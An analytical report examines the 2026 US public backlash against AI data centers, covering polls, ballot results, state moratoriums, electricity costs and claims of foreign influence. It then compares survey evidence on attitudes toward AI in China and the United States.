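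Salo (2026), in *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge*, an essay for the Atlantic Council think tank, argues that the United States could lose the AI race even if its engineers stay ahead of China's, because it may fail to build what AI needs. Salo, an energy consultant, considers worries about bills, water and tax breaks legitimate and wants companies and officials to answer them. A month later VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, described what Republicans and AI executives fear will happen. Voters would turn against data centers, Democrats would compete to restrict them, and Republicans would back away after seeing colleagues punished for their support. Fewer sites would open, AI companies would run short of compute, and investors would start to doubt that the spending will pay off. *America Won’t Lose the AI Race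 for Lack of Ideas* (2026), in the conservative Daily Signal, argues that even a six-month lead over China could prove decisive, which would make a year's delay a disaster.

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that AI is the technology that matters most to American economic and military strength, and that it is strategically risky for so many Americans to dislike it. McGuire worries that this dislike could lead to new laws as well as blocked data centers.

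Permit delays also raise financing costs. A developer who has borrowed to buy land and equipment owes interest while waiting for a permit, and the lab that planned to rent the site has less computing capacity to sell when capacity is already short.

### What Americans tell pollsters

A 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 64 percent of Americans did not think it a "good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate", 77 percent worried about higher electricity bills, and only 14 percent would be willing to live close to a data center. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) compares these results with a September 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap, in which 44 percent supported building data centers and 42 percent opposed it, and describes a dramatic shift in opinion.

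The Heatmap and Reuters/Ipsos polls can't show that opposition has risen, because someone who wants data centers built slowly could count as a supporter in the first and a critic in the second without having changed their mind. Huxiu's *AI竞争，美国比中国多了一个“大包袱”* (2026), a Chinese digest of the Brookings article, repeats the mistake by reporting that opposition climbed from 42 to 64 percent within a year. Its title means that America carries one more "big burden" than China in the AI competition.

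Several other polls have found majorities against new data centers. Gallup found 71 percent opposed to one in their area in May 2026. By comparison, 53 percent would oppose a nuclear plant nearby, according to The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?* In Ohio, 71 percent favored a temporary ban on new construction in a Bowling Green State University poll. In an NBC News exit poll in November, 76 percent said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

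| Poll | Date | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | September 2025 | Support for building data centers | 44% for, 42% against |
| Gallup | May 2026 | A data center in the respondent's area | 71% against |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 2026 | Whether building at a rapid rate is good | 64% think not |
| Bowling Green, Ohio only | October 2026 | A temporary ban on new construction | 71% for |
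| NBC News exit poll | November 2026 | A new data center in the respondent's community | 76% against |

Every row after the first shows a large majority for caution, which is solid evidence of public opinion in 2026. It is harder to tell how fast opinion changed, because the pollsters and the wording differ from row to row. Politicians think it has changed. A Washington Post study of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026 found that their comments on data centers went from mostly positive to significantly negative in both parties, and were more negative among Republicans.

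People who dislike data centers do not necessarily vote on the issue. In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. But *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, states that data center regulation was not among the top issues for most voters. These findings can both be true because people often call an issue important when asked about it by name, but may never mention it when asked to pick the country's biggest problem.

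### What voters decided in November 2026

*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states on November 3, 2026. In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* had listed at least five such measures, in four states. Other counts of the November votes differ slightly. Redbud Consulting, a polling firm, found that the industry lost 37 of 38 contests with complete results. Bloomberg Economics counted 46 measures that had passed or were on course to pass.

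The measures varied widely (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of them. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 homes and far below that of a large AI site. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centers. Illinois had seven measures, some only advisory. A Wisconsin community will now vote on any development that costs more than $450 million, and one in Nevada refused to open a particular valley to data centers.

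Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the campaign group Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages and won all ten. According to one of its founders, restrictions passed with more than 70 percent of the vote in places including Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton.

The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected stricter reviews of large developments by 325 to 105. The proposal would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city could approve a project (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). It would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital is already building there. The mayor opposed the proposal but warned against treating the result as a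 simple referendum on data centers.

These 41 places are not representative of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where opponents have already organized. Some of the bans also came before anyone had proposed a project, so the industry lost only a possible future site. Piqua's vote hurt the industry more. Residents of this city of 20,000 people, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center of up to 1.4 gigawatts, recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project.

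The races for governor may matter more than the local measures, since states control tax breaks, environmental permits and utility rules. According to Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition for the AI security company 10a Labs, 32 of the 34 winners whose races the AP had called supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums (temporary halts). Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one.

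The industry's largest loss was in Texas, where Democrat Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising a moratorium on data centers until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Senator-elect James Talarico, also a Democrat, wants to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers, which the watchdog group Good Jobs First puts at a projected $3.3 billion. Clayton Tucker, the new agriculture commissioner, says that ranchers everywhere feared for their water and that pledging to fight data centers was critical to winning. In Georgia, Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms has called for a pause on construction.

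Democrats did very well on election night for many reasons, including the cost of living and anger at the Trump administration, so a Democratic victory alone is weak evidence of how voters feel about data centers. Candidates' behavior during the campaign is better evidence. In Wisconsin, Democrat David Crowley initially opposed a moratorium on data centers, but came to support one after a Republican attacked him for being too friendly to the industry. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, made a similar shift under pressure from a Republican opponent. Candidates in both parties concluded that opposing data centers would win votes.

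### Whether China is stirring up the opposition

Some in the industry blame China for the resistance. According to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), NetChoice, a tech trade association, and other pro-AI groups say that bots and foreign accounts are flooding social media with posts against data centers, and they believe China and its proxies are directing them. One of the groups asked the chairs of the congressional intelligence committees to investigate. Salo repeated the charge in July and also accused Russia and Iran.

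The posts the groups collected do come from abroad. One X account based in South Asia attacked billionaires for pouring money into AI while laying off workers, and another based in Africa described a Georgia neighborhood where taps ran dry near a Meta data center. A Poland-based user posted about the cost of data centers to American savers. The Facebook page "Indiana Life", run from Bangladesh, has 44,000 followers and repeatedly posts that data centers will harm the state. "Kansas Life", also run from Bangladesh, makes the same claim about Kansas.

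None of these accounts is in China, and nothing in the list connects them to the Chinese government. Some of the content was based on real events. The Georgia post drew on stories like one in the New York Times, and the Polish post drew on a prediction the head of BlackRock had made. Indiana Life may have been run for profit. People in many countries earn advertising money by running pages about American places and posting whatever gets a reaction, as posts about data centers did in 2026. The groups admit that they cannot measure how much of the material comes from China or its proxies.

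The timing also casts doubt on the allegation. In January 2026, months before the posts on the list, NPR (2026) described hundreds of residents protesting in Hanover County, Virginia, with Republicans and Democrats on the same side. Even if every follower of Indiana Life lived in Indiana, they would make up less than one percent of the state's population. China has an interest in slowing American construction, so an investigation is reasonable and might find a real campaign. But a campaign large enough to explain a 71 percent majority would be hard to miss, and the published evidence falls far short of showing one.

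### What data centers do to household bills

Data centers can raise electricity bills, which is the cost most people fear, but they can also lower them. Much of a utility's spending goes to power plants, lines and substations, and stays the same however much electricity it sells. A data center that uses existing equipment spreads those costs over more sales, but the costs rise if the utility has to build new equipment to serve it.

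Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which works out to 10 cents of fixed cost per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or about 230 megawatts running around the clock. If the utility can serve it with spare capacity, the fixed cost falls to 8.3 cents, and a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year saves $167. If the utility must spend an extra $400 million a year on new plants and lines and charges everyone equally, the fixed cost rises to 11.7 cents and the same household pays $167 more. Household bills stay the same if the extra spending is $200 million a year. Regulators can prevent the $167 increase by making the data center pay the $400 million itself.

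When a data center pays for every wire on its own site, this does not fully protect households whose utilities buy electricity in a regional market. If a large new buyer arrives faster than new power plants do, the market price goes up for everybody.

Whether data centers raise household electricity bills depends on the place and the rules. Virginia, which has a very high concentration of data centers, commissioned an independent study in 2024 that projected residents could be paying up to $37 more a month by 2040. That figure is the top of a forecast range for a state with far more data centers than most, so it does not represent the whole country, but it shows that the fear of higher bills has a basis. Trent (2026), a supporter of building data centers, concedes in the blog post *The Politicization of AI Datacenters* that some utilities have passed costs on to households, but argues that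 critics often greatly exaggerate water use.

Voters are paying attention to who regulates utilities. Georgia elects its utility regulator, the Public Service Commission. Democrats won two of its five seats in 2025 after campaigns about utility bills. They won a third in November 2026, which gave them control of the commission.

### How much building opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch publishes the most widely used figures on blocked and delayed projects. Its *Q1 2026* reports a record of at least 75 such projects in the first quarter, worth about $130 billion, and says the number of active opposition groups more than doubled. Herrera (2026), in *After the midterms, Big Tech’s AI data center problem is only getting*, gives 45 projects worth roughly $68 billion for the second quarter. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports a further $64 billion halted in the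 third. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*.

| Period | Projects | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | not given | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April to June 2026 | at least 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
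| July to September 2026 | not given | $64 billion | Halted |

In the first half of 2026, opponents disrupted $198 billion of data center projects, more than in all of 2025. But the quarterly total fell by almost half between the first and second quarters, so the trend is less steady than headlines about records suggest. Cancellations doubled in the third quarter, which is worse for the industry than a rise in delays because a delayed project may still open.

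The $198 billion is not directly comparable to the $720 billion to $740 billion that the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. It counts the value developers announced for their projects, often for construction over many years, and some developers announce more than they will ever build. A developer who loses one site may also put the same servers on another, in which case the country loses time and perhaps some money, but no compute. Refusals are not always final, since developers have begun to sue towns that block them and have won some early victories.

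Still, some individual losses are large. Community opposition stopped a $12 billion campus in Wisconsin. In Utah, after months of protest, the investor Kevin O'Leary is scaling back the Stratos project, which was planned for 40,000 acres and perhaps 9 gigawatts.

### Moratoriums and the states that matter most

A developer blocked by a ban in one town can move to the next, but a statewide ban is harder to get around. No state had one until July 2026, when New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, stopped new permits for large data centers while regulators spend up to a year writing standards. Maine's legislature had passed a pause lasting until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Maine's next governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause.

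In Texas, Abbott acted before the election, first ordering an audit of data center projects and then, on September 21, telling the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits. Hinojosa's proposed moratorium would therefore extend a freeze that Abbott, a Republican, started. In Pennsylvania, Shapiro's August order still allows construction but sets new conditions on energy costs, transparency and the environment, and gives towns more say.

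Local governments have gone further. Ohio had 125 local moratoriums even before its November votes (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that local governments have more recently begun adopting restrictions before any developer has proposed a site, which removes potential fallback sites. Campaigners in Ohio also want to amend the state constitution to ban large data centers. The November election made this harder because the number of signatures an amendment needs is a share of the votes in the last race for governor, and *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data* (Kasler, 2026) reports that turnout was a record.

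The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity.

Dan Wang estimates that the United States has seven times as much compute as China. If both countries would otherwise double their compute every year, and restrictions block 45 percent of what the United States would add each year, American compute grows by only 55 percent a year. The American lead then shrinks from 7 times to 5.4 after one year, 4.2 after two and 3.3 after three, and China catches up after about seven and a half years. If the restrictions last only a year and companies then build what they had postponed, most of the loss is temporary.

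This severe case assumes that all of those states stop every planned project, that no company moves a project elsewhere, and that China can double its compute each year despite export controls on chips. Governors who favor "restrictions" often mean disclosure rules or fees, which would stop far fewer projects. But restrictions could also spread to other states, which would make the outcome worse than calculated.

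The effect would take time to appear. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*, a newsletter on the AI business, expect a huge amount of capacity to open in 2027 whatever the new governors do, and see real doubt about new capacity only from 2028. Two very large Texas sites are already under construction: the 1,820-megawatt Stargate Frontier and the 6,400-megawatt Nexus Hubbard, which is meant mostly for Anthropic. A rule that covers only new permits would probably not affect either.

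### What companies did after the vote

In the weeks after the election, public announcements by investors and companies dealt mostly with how and where to build, which suggests they did not expect the result to cripple construction. OpenAI published commitments to the communities that host its data centers and asked lawmakers for clear rules. *US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies* (Hess, 2026) reports that Nvidia is turning towards fitting its equipment into small existing buildings. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX expects to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the last quarter of 2026, wrote on election night that "Data centers in space" were looking "pretty appealing". Later in November, investors who knew the election results bought $81 billion of Anthropic shares.

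This is weak evidence because a month is a short time. The four hyperscalers published their latest plans a few days before the vote and will probably not update them until early 2027. Companies can also hold total spending steady while paying more for each site, in which case the damage would not show up in their budgets.

Analysts outside the companies expect some kind of slowdown, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026). Baron Fung of Dell'Oro Group, a market research firm, expects "two or three steps forward, one step back". Fung thinks companies will move some projects and carry more of the energy and financial burden themselves.

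### Whether companies can move or pay their way out

Companies that meet resistance can build elsewhere. Oracle's executives told investors in September that they do not assume every project will arrive on time and that they keep backup sites in the United States and abroad. Opposition also varies by region. Gallup found that 63 percent of people in the South were opposed, compared with 68 percent in the West, 75 percent in the Midwest and 76 percent in the Northeast. *Trump's AI Push Runs Into a Major Problem* (2026), published by the conservative site RedState, concludes that the places where companies build are more open to data centers.

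They are more open only by comparison, since a 63 percent majority is still opposed. Texas and Georgia, two of the biggest southern markets, have just elected governors who want a pause. Building data centers abroad is easier in some ways, and American firms would still own the compute. But the jobs and tax revenue would go to other countries, and the chips would be subject to another government's laws. This would be a loss for the United States in a race with China, even if the companies' accounts looked the same.

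Companies can also pay for the power they use. In July the Republican governors of Montana, Wyoming and Missouri joined a White House-brokered pledge that commits developers to cover a fair share of energy, water and grid costs. A bill introduced in Congress in June would require large users to pay for any grid upgrades they need. *Data center development in flux after midterm election results* (Owens, 2026) quotes an industry expert who thinks such policies would ultimately help developers by easing local concerns.

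The companies can afford it. If all of Virginia's about 3.4 million households faced the full $37 a month, the bill would come to about $1.5 billion a year, or 0.2 percent of what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. For companies this short of compute, paying the whole sum would be much cheaper than losing a year of construction.

Drapeau (2026), a commentator on technology policy, argues that the backlash comes from the bargain developers offer, and that President Trump and others are wrong to treat it as a communications problem. A better bargain could include more than electricity. Meta, for example, has announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in communities near its sites. But payment might not be enough, because it doesn't make a large industrial building smaller or move it farther from someone's house. That may be why data centers face more opposition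 than nuclear plants.

People also disagree about whether the anger is about the data centers themselves. If it is, money and better sites can reduce it. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) argues that data centers have become a proxy for wider fears about jobs and daily life, because AI companies can release a model without asking anyone, whereas a building needs a permit that residents can fight. The polls don't separate opposition to data centers from opposition to AI, since NBC asked voters about both in a single question. Residents' local complaints are mostly about water, noise, land and bills, all of which developers can do something about, though they can do little about the fear of losing a job to AI.

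By August, opposition to data centers had led Trump, the industry's most powerful defender, to speak out for it (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). He argues that fast construction is an economic priority and a matter of national security in the competition with China. *Myths of AI Data Centers Arent the Future of American Prosperity* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, disputes the security claim, arguing that American data centers rely on foreign chips and raw materials and that hasty construction could leave the country more vulnerable. This counters the claim that building makes the United States self-sufficient, but a country that depends on foreign suppliers can still gain a lead from having more compute.

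Trump's support for data centers also has limits. He can veto a national moratorium, but county boards decide whether to rezone land for data centers. Tom Tiffany, the Republican nominee for governor in Wisconsin and a close Trump ally, still ran advertisements attacking an opponent for welcoming them.

### Pressure for federal rules

Public distrust could lead to laws that limit AI models themselves, which would slow American AI even if every data center opened on time. McGuire expects job losses, hacking and government surveillance to make AI the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, and thinks this will end the near absence of federal regulation. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national moratorium on data center construction until strong rules are in place.

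A national moratorium is unlikely while Trump is president, even though Democrats have won control of Congress. The White House's own framework, released in March 2026, concentrated on overriding state AI laws. The industry has also tried to buy influence. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions on the midterms but achieved little, according to Ruddock.

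For the race with China, the details of any law would matter more than whether one passes. The American lead in models is only some months, so a rule that delayed each new release by half a year could let Chinese firms sell models nearly as good as those American firms sell, although American labs could keep developing and using stronger ones internally. McGuire rejects a drastic pause as politically unsustainable and wants the government to test models before deployment and spread the economic gains more widely while protecting the lead over China. McGuire argues that voters who feel protected are less likely to demand harsher measures later.

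## What surveys show about attitudes to AI in the two countries

In the main surveys that cover both countries, a far larger share of people in China than in the United States welcome AI. Analysts often conclude that China can put AI into offices, hospitals and streets without the kind of resistance that American companies faced over data centers in 2026. The gap is real, but part of it comes from who answers polls in China and how pollsters word their questions. Its effect on the AI race is hard to judge, because many Americans use AI tools they say they distrust.

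### Where the 84 percent comes from

The most quoted figure is that 84 percent of Chinese people are optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Dan Wang cites it in an essay for Freedom Frequency and credits Stanford, but the polling company Ipsos collected the data in Stanford HAI's report. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between March 21 and April 4, 2025.

According to FlowingData (2026), which quotes an article from the news site Rest of World, Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that "products and services using AI make me excited". In China 84 percent agreed, and in the United States 38 percent did. A person can be excited about AI and still expect it to do harm, but the gap was almost the same when Ipsos (2026) asked a question closer to optimism, whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 85 percent agreed, and in the United States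 38 percent did.

Ipsos left China's 2025 results out of its published tables and gave them to Stanford separately, but they are consistent with the results for 2024 and 2026. In 2024, 80 percent of respondents in China were excited about AI, compared with 34 percent in the United States. In 2026, the figures were 83 and 33 percent. The gap was 46 points in both 2024 and 2025, and 50 points in 2026.

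Chinese state media have used other figures. *61% vs. 26%* (Tian, 2026), an opinion article published by the state broadcaster CGTN, presents those two percentages in its headline as the real divide between China and the United States. They match none of the results for the two countries in Ipsos's 2026 tables, so they must come from another survey or another year and can't be compared directly with Ipsos's figures. They do point in the same direction, with a smaller gap of 35 points. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) reports that 69 percent of Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, but doesn't name the survey. This figure is 16 points below Ipsos's result on a very similar question.

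### The surveys side by side

In a November 2025 poll by Edelman, an American public relations firm, 87 percent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States, 36 percent in Britain, 39 percent in Germany and 67 percent in Brazil, according to *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025). Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025) adds that 54 percent of Chinese and 17 percent of Americans embraced greater use of AI.

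| Pollster and date | Respondents' view | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, March–April 2025 | AI products make me excited | 84% | 38% |
| Ipsos, March–April 2026 | AI products make me excited | 83% | 33% |
| Ipsos, March–April 2026 | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 38% |
| Ipsos, March–April 2026 | AI products make me nervous | 40% | 64% |
| Edelman, 2025 Trust Barometer | I trust AI | 72% | 32% |
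| Edelman, November 2025 | I trust AI | 87% | 32% |
| Edelman, November 2025 | I embrace greater use of AI | 54% | 17% |

The two Edelman figures for Chinese trust in AI, both from 2025, differ by 15 points. The Stimson Center quotes the lower one. Different questions or samples seem a more likely explanation than a jump in Chinese trust within the year while American trust stayed the same. Ipsos gives a margin of error of 3.5 points for its Chinese sample. The Edelman results suggest that the true uncertainty is several times larger, though still much smaller than the gap between the countries.

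American results also depend heavily on wording. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults between June 22 and 28, 2026, and found that 9 percent were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, and 37 percent were equally both. A few months earlier, Ipsos had found 33 percent of Americans excited, but its respondents could agree both that AI made them excited and that it made them nervous. Comparing China's 83 percent with Pew's 9 percent instead of Ipsos's 33 percent would therefore exaggerate the gap by 24 points.

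Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five high-quality American surveys to see how much question design matters. Offering a middle answer reduces the positive share, and Gallup's figure was also 9 percent, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. By contrast, Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries.

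Question wording can also lower the Chinese figures. In a 2024 Statista survey, only 35 percent of Chinese respondents were excited about using AI apps such as ChatGPT in daily life, a smaller share than in India, Vietnam, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia or Singapore. China is near the top of most rankings, but its position is less secure than the 84 percent figure suggests.

### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

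Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people aged 16 to 74 online in mainland China. It warns that they were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population and that the results reflect the "connected" part of the country. Rural and older Chinese people, who may have less to do with AI, are probably underrepresented. The American sample is representative of adults under 75.

Suppose the panel represents only 60 percent of Chinese adults, and the other 40 percent are no more excited about AI than Americans are. About 63 percent of Chinese adults would then be excited (0.6 × 83 + 0.4 × 33), which is 20 points below the published 83 percent but still almost twice the American 33 percent. If the panel represented only 40 percent of adults, the gap would close only if none of the others were excited.

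Chinese respondents may also give cautious answers, because AI is a national priority and criticizing it could feel like criticizing the government, even in an anonymous online poll. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Ipsos gives results for the other 31 countries but not for China on two of its most political questions, about AI-made political advertisements and the use of AI for national defense. On less political questions, the same Chinese respondents readily admitted to doubts. In the 2026 survey, 79 percent said they did not always trust AI tools, and 86 percent wanted companies to disclose their use of AI, compared with 82 percent of Americans. People who were hiding their real opinions would probably have hidden these too.

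Chinese and American respondents may also have different things in mind when they answer questions about AI. In China, 85 percent say that AI products have profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, compared with 36 percent of Americans. Chinese respondents may be thinking of payments, transport and delivery, while Americans may be thinking of chatbots and layoffs.

Some of the gap between the two countries may have nothing to do with AI. Ipsos found that 80 percent of Chinese and 41 percent of Americans trusted AI not to discriminate against any group, while 69 percent of Chinese and 38 percent of Americans trusted other people not to. The gap is 39 points for AI and 31 points for people, so about four-fifths of it would exist without any special feeling about AI. General trust or optimism fits these answers better than a habit of agreeing with pollsters, because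 that habit would also make Chinese people agree that AI makes them nervous, and they do so less than average. One pair of questions isn't enough to show how much of the gap in excitement has the same cause.

### Unease in China

In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 52 percent of Chinese workers thought AI was likely to replace their current job within five years, compared with 25 percent of American workers. The Chinese figure had risen from 43 percent in 2024, while the American one had hardly changed. Over the same two years, the share of people in China who were nervous about AI products rose from 34 to 40 percent.

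Despite this worry, 71 percent of the Chinese respondents expected AI to make their own job better and 55 percent expected it to improve the job market, while only 18 percent of Americans expected a better job market. Many Chinese workers seem to believe they would find other, perhaps better, work if AI replaced them. Americans tend to worry more about other people's jobs than their own. In Pew's June survey, 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in August 2024, but few think their own job is at risk soon.

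Chinese optimism about AI could prove fragile. People who are optimistic because they expect AI to bring them a better job may change their minds if it adds to China's already high unemployment. Opinion has less room to fall among Americans who are already pessimistic.

Surveys outside the commercial panels also find optimism, at least among people with good prospects. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm to society. Elite students are an even narrower group than Ipsos's panel, so the result is weak evidence of what factory workers or drivers think.

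### Why Chinese people are more optimistic

The usual explanations are rising living standards, the warnings of American labs, trust in government and control of the media. Other countries help test these explanations because each condition exists somewhere without the others. The table combines 2026 Ipsos results with 2025 figures, from Stanford HAI's report, on whether people trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly.

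| Country | Excited by AI products | Nervous about AI products | Trust government to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | 40% | no figure |
| India | 79% | 63% | 65% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 43% | 76% |
| South Korea | 74% | 40% | 46% |
| Japan | 47% | 31% | 32% |
| United States | 33% | 64% | 31% |
| Britain | 29% | 62% | 39% |
| Canada | 26% | 67% | 40% |

**Living standards.** The Stimson Center argues that people judge a new technology by what earlier ones did for them, which researchers call an "experiential prior". China lifted roughly 800 million people out of extreme poverty within a generation, and digital payments, transport and public services improved daily life over the same period. Many Americans associate technology with stagnant wages, factories moved abroad, gig work and online gambling. Most countries in the table fit this explanation. India, Indonesia and South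 Korea have all grown quickly within living memory, while Japan, Britain and Canada have not done so recently. South Africa is an exception, since 68 percent of people there are excited despite years of weak growth. Ipsos suggests that countries differ in whether people want to protect the status quo or change it, which would also explain South Africa.

Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, similarly attributes the difference among young people to their economic outlooks and job prospects. High unemployment in China makes this explanation harder to accept. Chinese optimism may reflect decades of growth more than the current job market, in which case a long slump would gradually erode it.

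**Warnings from American labs.** The timing of Americans' rising concern about AI fits Wang's charge that the labs frightened their own public, but it also fits a reaction to ChatGPT itself. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and the heads of several leading labs signed a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. Ipsos found a similar jump in nervousness around the world in the year after ChatGPT's release.

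Nervousness about AI is highest in Canada and Australia, at 67 percent, followed by New Zealand, the United States, India, Ireland and Britain. All of these countries have large English-language media, which would carry the labs' warnings furthest. But most of them also share other traits, such as high incomes and slow growth. In India, 79 percent are excited and 63 percent are nervous, which shows that people can hear the warnings and stay enthusiastic.

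Americans trust their government to regulate AI less than any other public in the Ipsos survey, and Ipsos describes the United States as an outlier for its combination of low trust and high nervousness. But Japan has almost the same level of trust and half the nervousness, and South Koreans are far more excited about AI than Canadians, though they trust their government only slightly more. Trust in government therefore can't be the main cause of attitudes to AI everywhere. Its role in China can't be checked with these data, because the published results include no Chinese figure for trust in government.

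Chinese newspapers and websites can't freely campaign against a national programme, which may keep some fears about AI from spreading. But similar attitudes can arise without censorship. South Korea has a free press, and its people are as nervous about AI as China's and only nine points less excited.

China's long experience of rising living standards best explains the gap in attitudes, though companies' predictions of mass unemployment may add to American fears. If living standards are the main cause, no American policy will close the gap soon, even if companies stop making those predictions.

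### Whether trust decides how fast AI spreads

The Stimson Center argues in an essay that deploying AI matters more than having the best model, and that trust will therefore help decide the AI race. Workers and customers must be willing to use AI, and people who consider it risky will avoid or oppose it. The center recommends giving Americans better reasons to trust AI through independent testing, protection for workers and a public say in how it is used. It advises against copying China, whose rapid adoption relies partly on weak protection for privacy and civil liberties.

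This argument is weakened by the fact that people use things they distrust. In June and July 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 Americans how often they used AI. Sixteen percent answered almost every day, 18 percent many times, 25 percent a few times, 20 percent once or twice and 21 percent never. The 79 percent who used it far exceed the 9 percent of Americans in Pew's survey who are more excited than concerned about AI.

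Chinese people are even more likely to say they use AI tools without always trusting them. In an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 79 percent of respondents in China agreed with the statement "I don't always trust AI tools, but I use them anyway", the largest share in any country. The United States had the smallest share, at 49 percent. That might mean that distrust keeps more Americans from using AI, as Stimson's argument predicts. But people who never use AI and people who trust it completely would both disagree with the statement, so we can't tell from the answers which group is more common.

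Americans who like AI use it more. *Asian Americans more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, survey finds* (General, 2026) reports that 70 percent of Asian Americans use chatbots, compared with 49 percent of Black and Hispanic adults and 46 percent of white adults, and that Asian Americans are the only one of these groups with more positive than negative views. Liking AI may lead people to use it, but using a helpful tool may also make people like it. Across the 32 countries in the Ipsos survey, people under 35 are more likely than older people to be excited about AI, and also more likely to be nervous about it.

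Americans may also have begun to turn away from AI. Between Annenberg's February and March survey and its summer one, the share who never used AI rose from 16 to 21 percent, and the share who used it many times or almost every day fell from 38 to 34 percent. Changes of this size could be partly chance, and they seem at odds with the labs' rapid growth in revenue. If the trend continued, it would be the best evidence so far for Stimson's view.

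Comparisons between countries are inconclusive. A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, described by Stanford HAI, covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. More than 80 percent of employees in China and India reported using AI at work regularly, against about half in most of North America and Europe. Trust was higher where use was higher. But the respondents were online, and measured use across whole populations rises with income per person, which favors the United States.

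Too much trust in AI can also be a disadvantage. In China, 52 percent of people say they don't check AI tools' output because they trust the tools, compared with 23 percent in the United States. A hospital or factory that adopts AI quickly but catches few of its mistakes may gain less than one that is slower and more careful.

Distrust of AI probably matters most where people can't choose whether it is used. Americans who dislike AI may still use a chatbot to write an email, because they can check the result and stop at any time. They have much less control when a hospital or employer uses AI on them. Ipsos found that 80 percent of Chinese people and 39 percent of Americans were comfortable with AI diagnosing illness from their symptoms. For screening job applicants, the figures were 76 and 38 percent. American hospitals and employers therefore have more reason than Chinese ones to fear complaints,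 lawsuits and new laws.

Attitudes to AI matter less for building data centers than Stimson's argument might suggest. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) describes a Fox News poll in which opponents of data centers mostly cited energy and water, and far fewer cited dislike of AI.

### Which country the world thinks is ahead

In June 2026, Public First, a London consultancy, asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States but not China, which country led in AI (GZERO Media, 2026). Respondents in 11 of the 15 countries put China ahead on capability and innovation. The exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*).

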